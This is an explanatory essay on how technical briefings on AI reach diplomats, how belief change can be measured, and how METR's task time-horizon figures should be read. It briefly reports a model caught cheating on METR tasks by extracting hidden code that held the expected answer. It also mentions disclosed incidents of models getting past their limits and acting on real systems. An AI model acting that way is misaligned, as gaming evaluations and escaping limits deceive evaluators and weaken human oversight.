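# How technical briefings shape what diplomats believe about AI capabilities

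## What diplomats negotiate about AI and who briefs them

A technical briefing is any document or talk that tells negotiators what a technology can do. Diplomats who negotiate about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on these briefings because few of them test AI systems themselves, and most work for governments without the staff to test the most capable ones. They negotiate over who gets access to computing power, how to check that a system is safe, whose technical standards apply and whether a weapon may choose its own target. To negotiate these issues, they need some idea of what AI can do now and may do soon. It is harder to determine whether a briefing changes what states agree to than whether it changes what diplomats believe.

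### Where the talks happen

Governments discuss AI in four main settings. One is the series of AI summits, where the host chooses the guests. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023 for a selected group of countries, and France hosted a later one in Paris in February 2025.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted by consensus a resolution that set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI every year. They present their assessment to governments, companies, academics and civil society at the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the two bodies, the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything. It held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's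 *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that participants discussed the risks of a widening gap between the AI superpowers and everybody else.

The UN Security Council discusses AI from time to time. At its open debate on the subject on 24 September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN Secretary-General briefed the Council's fifteen members (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

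The fourth setting, older than the others, is a Group of Governmental Experts that has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group works under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and decides by consensus. The UN Scientific Panel may examine only non-military AI, so delegates to these talks have to find technical advice elsewhere.

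### Delegates, capitals and small missions

A delegate is a diplomat or official who speaks for a state in a negotiation. Delegates' freedom to speak their own minds has varied widely over the centuries. Jönsson describes the medieval *nuncius*, a messenger who recited the ruler's words and had to travel home for new ones, and the later *procurator*, who could conclude a treaty and sometimes carried blank sheets the ruler had already sealed. Modern delegates fall somewhere between the two. Their governments send them instructions, and they report back. UNITAR's *Reporting* (2011), a chapter in the UN training institute's manual for delegates, treats the report home as part of the job. The report should tell the sending authority what happened at the conference and what else there was to learn there.

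The closest evidence on how this works for AI is a set of interviews in *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024). Bhila interviewed ten diplomats from small states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between May and December 2023, and also observed the autonomous weapons talks. Bhila found that every decision must normally pass through the capital, and that for a small state a quick decision without the capital's approval is "suicidal". When one African diplomat in New York pressed the issue of gender inequality in disarmament, officials in the capital called with a strong warning about introducing concepts that nobody had discussed.

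Each of Bhila's ten interviewees was their state's only disarmament diplomat in Geneva, a job that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as autonomous ones. Missions of this size are common. Foloppe's master's thesis, *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (2025), defines a small mission as one with five diplomats or fewer and gives the example of the Central African Republic, which has four. Fiji has a handful of staff in Geneva. *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*, published in The Round Table, reports that they represent the country in all UN agencies and in neighbouring countries and also do consular work.

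The workload has grown, with the General Assembly's agenda going from 120 items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, according to figures cited in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?* (Vlcek, 2023). The paper also found that delegations have grown over time and are generally larger than the five representatives states may formally name. But some states have far more people to share the work than others. In a story from one of Bhila's interviews, a small-state diplomat responsible for the group's whole report was asked which paragraph they were in charge of by a delegate from an arms-producing country, who assumed that every state divided the paragraphs among its lawyers and engineers.

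Small states respond by concentrating on a few issues. The Forum of Small States has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) describes how such states become recognised experts on their chosen issues and use that expertise as leverage. AI has to compete with other issues to be chosen. Three of Bhila's interviewees said "bread and butter" issues come first, and one called it far-fetched even to think about autonomous weapons.

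Delegates from small states are often experienced. Lehigh University reports research showing that small states keep their UN ambassadors in post much longer than large ones do; Liechtenstein's has served for more than 20 years. Long service builds contacts and knowledge of the rules and issues, although it probably helps less with a technology that changes every few months. One of Bhila's interviewees gave the example of Palestine, whose one-woman delegation to the weapons talks made arguments that the United States took very seriously.

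Other states rely on outside experts. Klöck and Castro (2022) argue that small states in climate negotiations can enlist campaign groups, think tanks and other experts to boost their numbers and provide scientific, legal or diplomatic help. There is no obvious reason why AI negotiations should be different, and many organisations are offering such help.

### The briefings and their suppliers

Technical briefings come in four kinds. A primer is a short introduction for readers without technical training. UN News (2026) published one in July that explains the UN Scientific Panel's findings in everyday language. A briefing paper is written for a particular meeting or agenda item. In spring 2025, while states were negotiating how the UN Scientific Panel should work, academics at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote one on the first draft of the text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel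 on AI Input* (2025). It includes their own proposals, such as allowing each working group up to three specialists with ties to industry. Delegates reading such a paper have to separate its factual claims from its recommendations.

Expert testimony is a spoken statement by an invited specialist, such as Bengio's to the Security Council. A scientific assessment is a review of existing research, written for governments by a commissioned group of experts. The UN Scientific Panel writes one, and the UK government earlier commissioned another on the safety of advanced AI, with an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. Bengio chaired the UK-commissioned report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. A delegate who consults both assessments and listens to the testimony therefore hears from him three times, though he writes the assessments with many colleagues.

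UN bodies, think tanks, campaign groups and companies all brief diplomats on AI. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, advertised a two-day course in Geneva for June 2026, *Workshop on Digital Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, at $1,000 per person. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes a four-day online training that the Dutch think tank gave to Southeast Asian diplomats. Campaign groups are most visible in the weapons talks, where they openly argue for a ban. Companies speak at UN meetings, but they play a larger role by holding most of the test results that everyone else's briefings draw on.

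There is a little direct evidence of what diplomats want from briefings. In February 2026 ambassadors, UN officials, experts and company representatives met in New York to discuss the year ahead. The organisers' summary, the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), records a wish for clear priorities over exhaustive technical detail, and for scientists who can convey uncertainty "without paralysis or alarmism". The summary does not name the speakers, so this may be the view of the diplomats or of the people who brief them.

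### Capability, benchmark, agent

Capability is one of three technical terms that recur in nearly every briefing. It means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it usually does in use. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that several systems performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that the systems can solve very hard problems posed in that form, but it does not show how often they make mistakes in a ministry's daily work.

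A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, tests scientific reasoning at the level of a doctoral student. The best system answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023, and the best systems now answer about 95%.

An AI agent plans a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out, with little human direction. The Panel's example is the "self-driving" chemistry laboratory, where an agent can choose an experiment, have the equipment run it and use the result to choose the next one. Such laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold.

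### Who can check

The Panel also found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the specialists to judge the strongest models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. If that is right, most delegates have no colleague at home who can tell them whether a briefing is accurate.

The evidence for the finding is somewhat weaker than its wording suggests. The Panel cites a UN trade and development count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count measures attendance, which is only loosely related to expertise. For rich countries, the Panel cites a shortage of technical staff in most governments. The Panel also has a stake in the finding, since its own job is to supply the missing assessments. But the finding matches what Bhila's diplomats described. The Panel also observes that government experts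 mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, which would apply even to a well-staffed ministry.

News coverage dropped some of the Panel's qualifiers. Reuters' *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* changed "including many advanced economies" to "including advanced economies". The Panel wrote that most states depend on systems they cannot "fully adapt" to local conditions, and the UN News explainer left out "fully". These changes are small, but a delegate who has time for only the news story or the explainer gets a less qualified claim than the one the scientists agreed on.

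### From briefing to agreed text

A state's negotiating position is what it says it will accept, propose or refuse, which is different from what its delegate believes about AI. In the Security Council debate at which Bengio spoke, the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reports. He was talking about who should govern AI, so his statement is not evidence of how capable he thinks it is. A government can accept a scientist's whole account of the technology and still refuse an international regulator, and another can want the regulator for reasons that have little to do with the science.

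A briefing can affect an agreement only through four steps, any of which can fail: the briefing changes what the delegate believes, the delegate advises the capital based on that belief, the capital changes its position, and the new position gets into the text.

1. From briefing to belief. Delegates may not read the briefing, or may read it and remain unconvinced. Time alone can be the obstacle: the UN Scientific Panel launched its report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened, with a weekend in between. Language can be another. On the launch page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French.
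2. From belief to advice. A persuaded delegate still has to make the case at home, to officials who may know less about the subject and care less. Bhila found that delegates must first become experts themselves and then convince the capital that the topic is worth pursuing. Some will reasonably decide to spend that effort on something else.
3. From advice to position. The capital can read the advice, agree with it and leave the instructions as they were. Some of Bhila's interviewees said that small developing states hold back on autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade and development. Another diplomat had views on the weapons question but told Bhila "we are waiting to see what our partners think", which Bhila took to mean China and Russia.
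4. From position to text. Where a forum decides by consensus, as the weapons talks do, one determined state can keep a proposal out however many others have come round to it.

Bhila's interviews show that the second and third links do break. They cannot show how often, because they cover only ten anonymous diplomats, all working on weapons.

In some small states, fewer people may stand between a briefing and the country's position. Most of the states Bhila studied have no national policy on AI, and their capitals cannot send help. One diplomat spoke of capitals 12 or 14 hours away by plane that could not spare a single expert, while other delegations brought eight. A delegate who learns the subject and wins over the ministry may write the position almost alone. A good briefing could then matter more than it would to a large delegation with a settled policy, though nobody has measured this.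 But the trade bargains show that a position can change without anyone's beliefs changing, so if a state shifts its position soon after a briefing, the timing alone is weak evidence that the briefing caused the shift.

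## Finding out what delegates believe and how far a briefing can move them

The step from briefing to belief is the easiest of the four to measure. It requires asking the same person the same question before and after the briefing. A delegate may leave convinced that AI agents will soon do a month's work alone, but without the first answer, nobody can tell whether they learned this from the briefing or already believed it.

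### Asking for a probability

A prior belief is what a person thought likely before receiving the briefing. To measure it, a briefer should ask for the probability of an event by a given date, with an agreed way of settling whether it happened. For example, a briefer could ask, "How likely is it that, by the end of 2027, the UN Scientific Panel will report that an AI agent has finished, without human help, a software project that takes a skilled person a month?" If two delegates answer 20% and 60%, they disagree about the same event, and in 2028 anyone can check whose estimate was closer. "Will AI soon replace programmers?" is a bad question because delegates can interpret "soon" and "replace" in very different ways.

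Officials can answer questions about probability, though they tend to be too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, some of them from foreign ministries. Each survey asked officials to estimate the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Officials made much the same errors on forecasts as on present facts, so a briefer can learn something about delegates' judgement by asking questions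 whose answers are already known.

Friedman graded the officials with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A delegate who answers 20% scores 0.04 if the statement is false and 0.64 if it is true, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A score like this is worth keeping because a briefing can move people a long way in the wrong direction, and a study that measured only movement would count that as a success.

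These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably think harder about real decisions. But two minutes of training made them noticeably less overconfident, which suggests that a short warm-up is worth the time. More than 90% of most classes took part in Friedman's survey, because the officials' colleges included it in their courses and each participant received personal feedback. By contrast, about 20% of the small Geneva missions that Foloppe approached agreed to interviews. Training courses for diplomats, like those that UNITAR and Clingendael run, would be a good place to try Friedman's method.

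The form of the question also affects how well delegates can answer it. In the Paris climate experiment described below, policymakers had to spread their probabilities over four temperature ranges, and only 18% gave numbers that added up to 100%. People's probabilities usually add up when there are only two possibilities, but with more they tend to give each one too much. A yes-or-no question is therefore safer for a busy delegate, although it collects less information.

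### Weight on advice

Weight on advice is the share of the distance between the prior belief and the briefed figure that a person moves after a briefing:

weight on advice = (belief after − belief before) / (briefed figure − belief before)

Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent will complete the month-long software project by the end of 2027. The briefing puts the chance at 70%. Afterwards the delegate says 35%. The delegate has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, so the weight is 15/50, or 0.3. Other answers give other weights:

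| Before | Briefed figure | After | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 70% | 35% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | −0.2 |
| 65% | 70% | 75% | 2 |

The delegate in the fourth row moved away from the briefed figure. The delegate in the last row moved past it, and the weight is so large only because this delegate's first estimate was already close to the briefed figure. If a delegate already holds the briefed figure, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Such cases cause little trouble in practice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that perhaps fewer than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

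Averages are a bigger problem. If half of a group ignores the briefing and the other half moves 60% of the way to its figure, the average weight is 0.3, although no delegate has a weight near 0.3. It is better to report how many delegates did not move, moved part of the way, or adopted the figure.

Delegates' beliefs may change after a briefing for some other reason, such as a news story that morning. Delegates can fill in a questionnaire a week ahead, and then half can answer it again just before the briefing and half just after. The difference between the halves is a fair estimate of the briefing's effect.

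A weight of 0.3 would be ordinary. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, an early review of laboratory experiments put the average at 0.2 to 0.3, and a more recent analysis that pooled many studies put it at 0.39. The participants, who were not diplomats, typically estimated a quantity, saw another person's estimate and could then revise their own.

The right weight depends on who knows more, so a low weight is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness. If delegate and briefer are equally good judges and make independent mistakes, the delegate should average the two estimates, which means a weight of 0.5. Bednarik and Schultze note in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that averaging two estimates usually beats trying to pick the better one. Giving more weight to the better judge can do better still, but only if one can tell who that is. A briefer who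 has seen the test results probably deserves more than 0.5, but a delegate with no technical colleague at home may have no way of knowing whether a particular briefer has seen them.

### The Paris climate experiment

The best evidence on how negotiators treat a technical forecast comes from climate talks. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They describe more than half of them as active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, but their table counts 104, slightly under half.

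Interviewers met each policymaker individually. They first asked the policymaker to assume that every country would carry out its emissions pledge, and to give the probabilities that the world in 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. The briefing then showed one possible path for global emissions, roughly constant through the century, and a chart of the warming that 30 climate models predicted for that path. The models came from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Finally, the policymaker gave the four probabilities again, this time for the path in the briefing.

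Before the briefing, the typical policymaker put the chance that warming would stay below 2°C at only 8%. The conference then adopted an agreement to keep warming "well below 2°C". These are consistent because a target isn't a forecast, but the delegates' beliefs would have been a very poor guide to their negotiating positions.

After seeing the models, 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four numbers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between sets of probabilities by treating the four numbers as coordinates in space. The average distance to the forecast fell from 0.41 before the briefing to 0.32 after it, so the policymakers closed about a fifth of the gap. This suggests a weight on advice nearer the bottom of the laboratory range than the top, though the two measures are not quite the same, because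 an answer made of four numbers can change without moving towards or away from the forecast. The second answers were closer to the policymakers' own first answers (0.21) than to the forecast.

Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues call this result robust, and it appears on most of their measures. It is weaker on the two measures that combine all four temperature ranges, where the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers rescale everyone's answers to add up to 100%.

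The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment in May 2016 with European MBA students who were playing delegates in a two-day simulated climate negotiation in Rotterdam. The main text gives their number as 140 and the methods section as 113. The students started from similar beliefs but moved further, and 25% of them adopted the forecast almost exactly. They had prepared for months, so ignorance of the subject doesn't obviously explain the difference. But they were 17 years younger on average and took part after the Paris Agreement rather than during the talks. Any of this could have affected their answers.

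Each participant saw one of three charts, assigned at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the mean. One chart had nothing else, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the third chart were more likely to end up closer to the forecast than they had started, except in the range above 4°C. Policymakers found the three charts about equally credible.

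This result is encouraging for anyone who fears that showing expert disagreement will make a briefing less persuasive, but it is fragile. The advantage was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' measures, and the students showed no such effect. Someone briefing delegates on AI could reasonably show each forecaster's estimate alongside the average, but should test this on delegates first.

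### Why the policymakers held back

Bosetti and colleagues offer three possible explanations and say that their data cannot separate them. The data do count against some versions, however.

One possible explanation is confidence, since people who feel sure of their first answer have less reason to change it. The policymakers were more confident than the students, with a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecast. But negotiators were no more confident than the other policymakers, and even those who felt unsure stayed far from the forecast. Confidence may therefore help explain why policymakers moved less than students, but not why negotiators moved less than other policymakers. Friedman's results also suggest that overconfidence isn't peculiar to officials, since 775 people recruited online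 were about as overconfident on the same questions.

Another explanation is loyalty to the national position. A negotiator may hesitate to give a stranger a number that conflicts with what their country is arguing in the talks. This would explain why the unsure negotiators still did not move, and it fits Bhila's account of diplomats who clear every decision with the capital. It fits less well with the results by country. Among policymakers from climate-vulnerable, emerging and high-emitting countries, negotiators were no further from the forecast than non-negotiators. If loyalty were the cause, negotiators from at least some of these countries should have been further from it, unless officials who don't negotiate feel just as bound by the national position. The country groups also overlap, and Bosetti and colleagues could not assign a country to about 60 of the 217 participants, so this test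 is weak.

If negotiators privately accepted the forecast but out of loyalty did not say so, the briefing worked and the interview did not detect it. A briefer can reduce this risk by collecting answers anonymously and by asking delegates separately what they personally expect and what their government expects. Diplomats are used to this distinction, and several of those Foloppe interviewed pointed out that their answers were personal and might not match their government's position.

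The last explanation is that policymakers answered an easier question than the one the researchers asked. In the second question, the researchers told them to take the emissions path as given. Someone who thought the path unrealistic might have ignored this instruction and repeated how warm they expected the world to be. Their second answer would then reasonably stay near their first, and would tell us little about whether they trusted the climate models. Experienced policymakers have more opinions about future emissions than students do, so they might be more prone to this.

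This seems the most serious of the three problems, and nothing in the experiment rules it out. The questions before and after the briefing were different. Anyone measuring weight on advice should use exactly the same wording both times. If the briefing depends on an assumption, such as that companies keep increasing the computing power they use, both questions should include that assumption.

### What carries over to AI

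The experiment suggests that one briefing will probably move most delegates part of the way towards a forecast and leave a sizeable minority unmoved, though the exact percentages probably don't transfer to AI. Bosetti and colleagues think it is rational for anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models to adopt the forecast. That standard was defensible in Paris, where the briefing summarised 30 models from an assessment process that governments had known for decades. By contrast, the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report only in July 2026, and AI forecasts vary so much that it is often unclear which figure a sensible delegate should adopt.

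In a survey for *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security practitioners for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. A delegate who starts at 20%, hears "33%" from a briefer and stays at 20% has a weight on advice of zero, but is still within the middle half of the experts' answers.

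The newness of AI as a subject could also make delegates easier to persuade. Delegates who have followed climate talks for years have had time to form firm views, while many who now handle AI took it on alongside several other subjects. In Paris, the less confident policymakers moved closer to the forecast, at least if they were not negotiators. If AI delegates are less confident, a briefing might move them further than the Paris figures suggest, whether or not the briefing is right.

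On the other hand, delegates have used AI themselves, whereas no one has experienced the year 2100. The diplomats in Foloppe's interviews describe using AI to summarise meetings and draft speeches. This gives them good evidence about chatbots on office tasks but very little about agents that work alone for days. A delegate may nevertheless feel well informed about both. It would make sense to ask delegates which systems they have used, and for what, before asking them for probabilities.

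Questions about AI can have answers within a year or two, rather than in 2100 as in the Paris study, so a briefer can eventually check whether the delegates who changed their beliefs became more accurate.

### What officials and foreign policy experts believe about AI

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the most detailed recent source on what people in government expect from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' referrals, and offered participants $150 each. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, all were in the United States, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and 28% named diplomacy as an area of expertise.

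The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median date for systems that far surpass humans was 2038, though twenty respondents said such systems would never exist. On the question about losing control, 87% gave a probability of at least 10%. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

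These numbers probably overstate concern about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the study and took part as a partner, has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The answers could still be accurate, but a briefer who quotes them should mention how participants were recruited and who funded the study.

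The question's wording was also ambiguous. "Operates outside human control" could describe an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment for an afternoon, or one that humans can never switch off again. Soon after the survey closed, developers disclosed several incidents of the milder kind, in which models got past their limits and acted on real computer systems. A respondent who had the milder meaning in mind should have answered close to 100%, while one thinking of a permanent takeover might have said 5%. Some of the wide spread in the answers may therefore come from different readings of the question. Several respondents also objected to the term AGI, which they thought companies define to suit themselves.

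Asking for more detail led to inconsistent answers even in this expert group. For questions about dates, respondents were asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Nineteen gave years in an impossible order, for instance with the 90% date before the 50% date.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, ran its own survey at almost the same time, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR recruited respondents from its members and a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Among those who gave their background, 84% were in North America and fewer than 40 were officials (12% worked for a national government and 4% for an international organisation).

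CFR asked how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Respondents moved a slider from 0, meaning two or three actors, to 100, meaning dozens. While 46% expected concentration and 54% expected the ability to spread, only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the first group expects progress to keep depending on ever more data and computing power, which few can afford, and that the second expects breakthroughs to make advanced AI cheap.

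Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The older group made up 41% of those who gave their age, so a younger sample might well have reversed the overall result. CFR also asked who will be able to build AI, not what AI will be able to do. The slider scores can't be read as probabilities, because a respondent at 50 may expect about ten developers or may have no idea.

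### What is known about UN delegates

Neither survey sampled UN delegates, and no published survey appears to have asked them for probabilities about what AI can do. Friedman's study included officials from foreign ministries but did not focus on AI. *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025) surveyed 39 diplomats and other foreign policy staff, from ambassadors to trainees, about which AI tools they use, what stops them from using more and what training they want. Respondents used AI mostly for communication and managing information, and much less for advanced tasks such as prediction. These findings are useful for planning a course, but they don't show what the diplomats think the best systems can do.

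Foloppe's interviews come closest to showing what delegates believe about AI. He asked six diplomats, from the missions of Andorra, Malta, Latvia, Barbados, the Central African Republic and Nauru, to define AI in their own words. In his summary, the Andorran diplomat describes it as an ever-growing encyclopedia that gives instant answers, the Maltese diplomat as a program that teaches itself and can predict trends, and the diplomat from Nauru as "self-thinking software". Six people can't represent the UN's membership, and Foloppe did not ask them for probabilities.

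The answers do show how differently people might understand the same briefing. Someone who thinks of AI as an encyclopedia may take "more capable" to mean that it knows more facts, and may not think of an agent that acts on its own. Asking delegates for a one-sentence definition of AI before the briefing takes a minute, and would help the briefer see which of them need an explanation of agents before they can put a meaningful probability on what agents will do.

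## Turning test results into statements a delegate can rely on

A delegate who understands what an AI agent is still needs to know how good agents are, and most briefings use a test result to show this. Several people may have shortened that result before it reaches the delegate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is a useful document to check because delegations had it for the July meeting in Geneva. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, wrote the five-page sheet in June. The sheet is more careful than many, with 24 notes and a success rate beside its most striking claim.

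### What to find out about a claim

The briefer should first follow the claim back to the people who ran the test. The sheet's notes often stop short of them. Six of the 24 lead to the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly digest of other people's results. Once the briefer has the original, there are six things to write down:

- the task, including the field it comes from
- the conditions, such as tools, time limits and outside help
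- the success rate
- the comparison group, if the claim compares AI with people
- the date of the test, which may be years before the date of the briefing
- who ran the test, and whether the developer could change or block the results

The date of a test result is easy to lose. The Future of Life Institute writes in the present tense that AI models can correctly answer 79% of questions about United States culture and 12% about Ethiopian culture. The paper that reported these figures appeared in June 2024, so the models are at least two years old. The gap may well persist, but an Ethiopian delegate who quotes 12% could be embarrassed by anyone with a newer figure.

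Going back to the original also helps with unclear wording. According to the sheet, each engineer at the AI company Anthropic produces "eight times more code every three months" than "between 2021 and 2025". Taken literally, this means an engineer now writes eight times as much code in one quarter as in that whole period. The institute presumably means eight times the quarterly average for those years.

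### How METR estimates a time horizon

The sheet's most important claim for negotiators is that AI agents can complete software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks that would take a human programmer almost 17 hours, with a 50% success rate. According to the sheet, that task length was almost 6 hours in September 2025 and around 10 minutes two years ago, and it doubles roughly every four months. The accompanying note cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

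The 17 hours are a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with results that a computer can check. The 2026 collection had 228, from tasks that take a person a second to some that take more than 20 hours.
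2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

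In March, METR (2026) set out the equation for the curve. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the task length equals h, the chance is 1/2. For the chance to be 80%, the term (task length / h)^β has to equal 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This is always shorter than h, because an agent fails less often on shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on β. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, noted at the time. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, and the formula then gives the other rows of this table:

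| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. If the agent behind the 17-hour figure resembles either of these two, its 80% horizon is between one and a half and three hours. The fact sheet doesn't give an 80% figure, which would probably matter more than the 50% figure to a ministry deciding whether to hand work to an agent.

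A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so an agent's chance of completing any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The hours in a 17-hour horizon measure how long the work takes a human, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

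The people METR compared with AI were also new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew it well would probably have been faster. The tasks are tidier than most paid work because they come with clear instructions and need no discussion with colleagues. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes company chiefs changing strategy because of METR's chart, which does not measure how many jobs AI can replace.

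### Whether the horizon was 17 hours

The institute's note dates METR's page to 8 May 2026. On that day METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The sheet's "almost 17 hours" is above that limit, and the institute left out the notice. Writing "at least 16 hours, which is about as much as the test can measure" would have been safer and no less impressive.

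Estimates of long time horizons are unreliable because METR has few long tasks. When it enlarged its collection in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The rest had estimated times, and METR later concluded that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The published margins of error often run from half the stated horizon to double it.

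Reasonable choices in the analysis can change a model's time horizon substantially. METR found that excluding the tasks it has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. METR also tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This should make the model look better, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because, without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply. METR also corrects its past results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, so two briefers could honestly give different horizons for the same model.

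Cheating is another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had first passed.

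### How fast the horizon is growing

The sheet's figures give two different doubling times. The increase from 10 minutes to 17 hours over two years is a factor of 102, or 6.7 doublings, which makes 3.6 months per doubling. The increase from 6 hours in September 2025 to 17 hours in May 2026 is a factor of 2.8, or 1.5 doublings in eight months, which makes 5.3 months per doubling. A delegate who did this arithmetic would conclude that progress had slowed.

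The September figure is probably wrong, however. METR estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released a month earlier, so it is hard to see which model could have reached almost 6 hours by September. The figure may belong to a later model. If the starting point is GPT-5 in August, the horizon doubled about every three months, and progress sped up.

The report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a few weeks after the sheet, cites one study as finding a doubling "every four to seven months". The two ends of that range probably describe different periods rather than a margin of error. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a doubling time of around 7 months over the previous six years. METR's later estimate for the period since 2023 is about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a range of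 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert. A briefer who wants to describe recent progress should therefore use the four-month figure and say which years it covers.

The choice matters because doublings compound:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | The sheet's figures for two years | 10 times |
| 4 months | The sheet's stated rate and the Panel's lower figure | 8 times |
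| 5.3 months | The sheet's figures since September 2025 | 4.8 times |
| 7 months | The Panel's higher figure | 3.3 times |

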